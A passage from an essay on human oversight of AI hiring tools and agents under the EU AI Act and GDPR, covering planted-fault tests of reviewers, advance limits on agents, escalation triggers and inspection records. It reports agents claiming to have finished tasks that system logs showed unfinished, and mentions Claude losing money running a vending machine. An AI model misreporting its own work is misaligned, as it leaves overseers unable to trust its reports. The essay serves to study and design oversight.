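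But half the applications in that test contain a fault, which would keep anyone alert. At a more realistic fault rate of 2%, a test with 100 faults would require 5,000 applications and take 500 hours. A cheaper option is to plant a few faults in the recruiter's ordinary work throughout the year. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Planted faults also need an undisputed right answer. A misread date has one, but people often disagree about whether a ranking is fair because they define fairness in incompatible ways. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a test should also give more weight to a fault that loses someone a job than to one that moves them from 20th to 25th place.

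Green proposes that agencies justify their oversight plans with evidence before using an algorithm, which would make results like these a condition of deployment. This is reasonable for a welfare agency that decides hundreds of thousands of cases. A small employer could hardly run its own experiment, but a vendor could test recruiters from several clients and publish the results in the instructions for use. The instructions would have to state the working conditions in the test, because an employer can't use a catch rate measured at six minutes per application to predict how a recruiter will do with 35 seconds.

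Testing can also save money. If testing shows that reviewers catch almost nothing, the organisation can stop paying for the review, but it then has to find another safeguard or stop using the system.

### Who can supervise an agent?

All of these designs require an identifiable decision to review. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps toward a goal, such as searching for candidates, writing to them, comparing their answers and arranging interviews. A recruiter who had to approve every step would lose most of the time the agent saved.

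Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14(4) of the AI Act, which lists what an overseer must be able to do, presupposes control that is difficult to establish over agents. It assumes that a person can understand the system's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse it. But agents can act faster than a person can follow, and may pass work to other agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has predicted which events should trigger it. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions, such as sending a rejection email, can't be reversed.

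In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. A stop button would have helped only if someone had noticed that small, individually plausible decisions were adding up to a loss. Results improved later, when Anthropic used better models and oversight tools.

The proposal in Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, is to move much of the supervision to before the agent starts. A person writes down the conditions under which it may act, inspects what it did, and then revises them. For a hiring agent, these conditions might include:

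- a purpose, such as finding the best-qualified candidates for 40 jobs;
- limits on its authority, such as permission to arrange interviews but not to reject anyone;
- considerations to weigh, such as that a career gap isn't in itself a sign of poor performance;
- triggers for calling a person, such as an applicant who mentions a disability, or an unusually low invitation rate for one group.

The last trigger could catch a problem that no single decision reveals. In Baum and colleagues' example, an agent manages a professor's calendar and has a good reason for each meeting it declines. But over a week, it turns away mostly students who need supervision, which the professor would never have wanted.

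### Would advance limits satisfy the law?

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14 because the person can monitor the agent through its records, interpret its reasons, change its instructions and stop it. They match these abilities to four of the five listed in Article 14(4), leaving out awareness of automation bias. That bias could easily affect someone who reads an agent's plausible explanations of its own conduct.

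Advance limits alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight during use. An employer that wrote careful instructions and looked at the results a month later would have no such oversight. Baum and colleagues accept this and treat advance limits as an addition to intervention during use. The combination seems workable if the agent must wait for approval before any irreversible step and can otherwise act freely.

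It is less clear who has to do the work. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures providers specify. Baum and colleagues suggest that writing an agent's limits could fall under the deployer's duty in Article 26 to follow the instructions for use. They leave open whether writing the limits might modify the system enough to make the deployer a provider, which has far heavier duties.

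Article 22 of the GDPR is a separate obstacle. If the agent rejects an applicant and no person considers her case, the decision is still solely automated, even if someone wrote the rules carefully beforehand.

Advance limits also depend on good records. To find out why an agent rejected or overlooked someone, an inspector would need:

- the version of the limits in force at the time, and who approved it;
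- each action the agent took, with the information and reasons behind it;
- each occasion on which it called a person, and what that person did;
- summaries that reveal patterns across thousands of actions.

An inspector needs more than the agent's own account of its work. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when the computer system showed they had not. The record of a sent email, for example, should come from the email server. The inspector also needs tools to search and summarise the stored explanations, and time to use them, because there may be too many to read.

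Baum and colleagues warn that documented limits and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does. A planted test would help here too. The employer could give the agent a task that should trigger a call to a person, then check whether the agent makes the call and the person responds correctly. Baum and colleagues say companies should postpone using a high-risk agent if it can't meet the conditions for effective oversight, and they think the evidence on current agents favors postponement.
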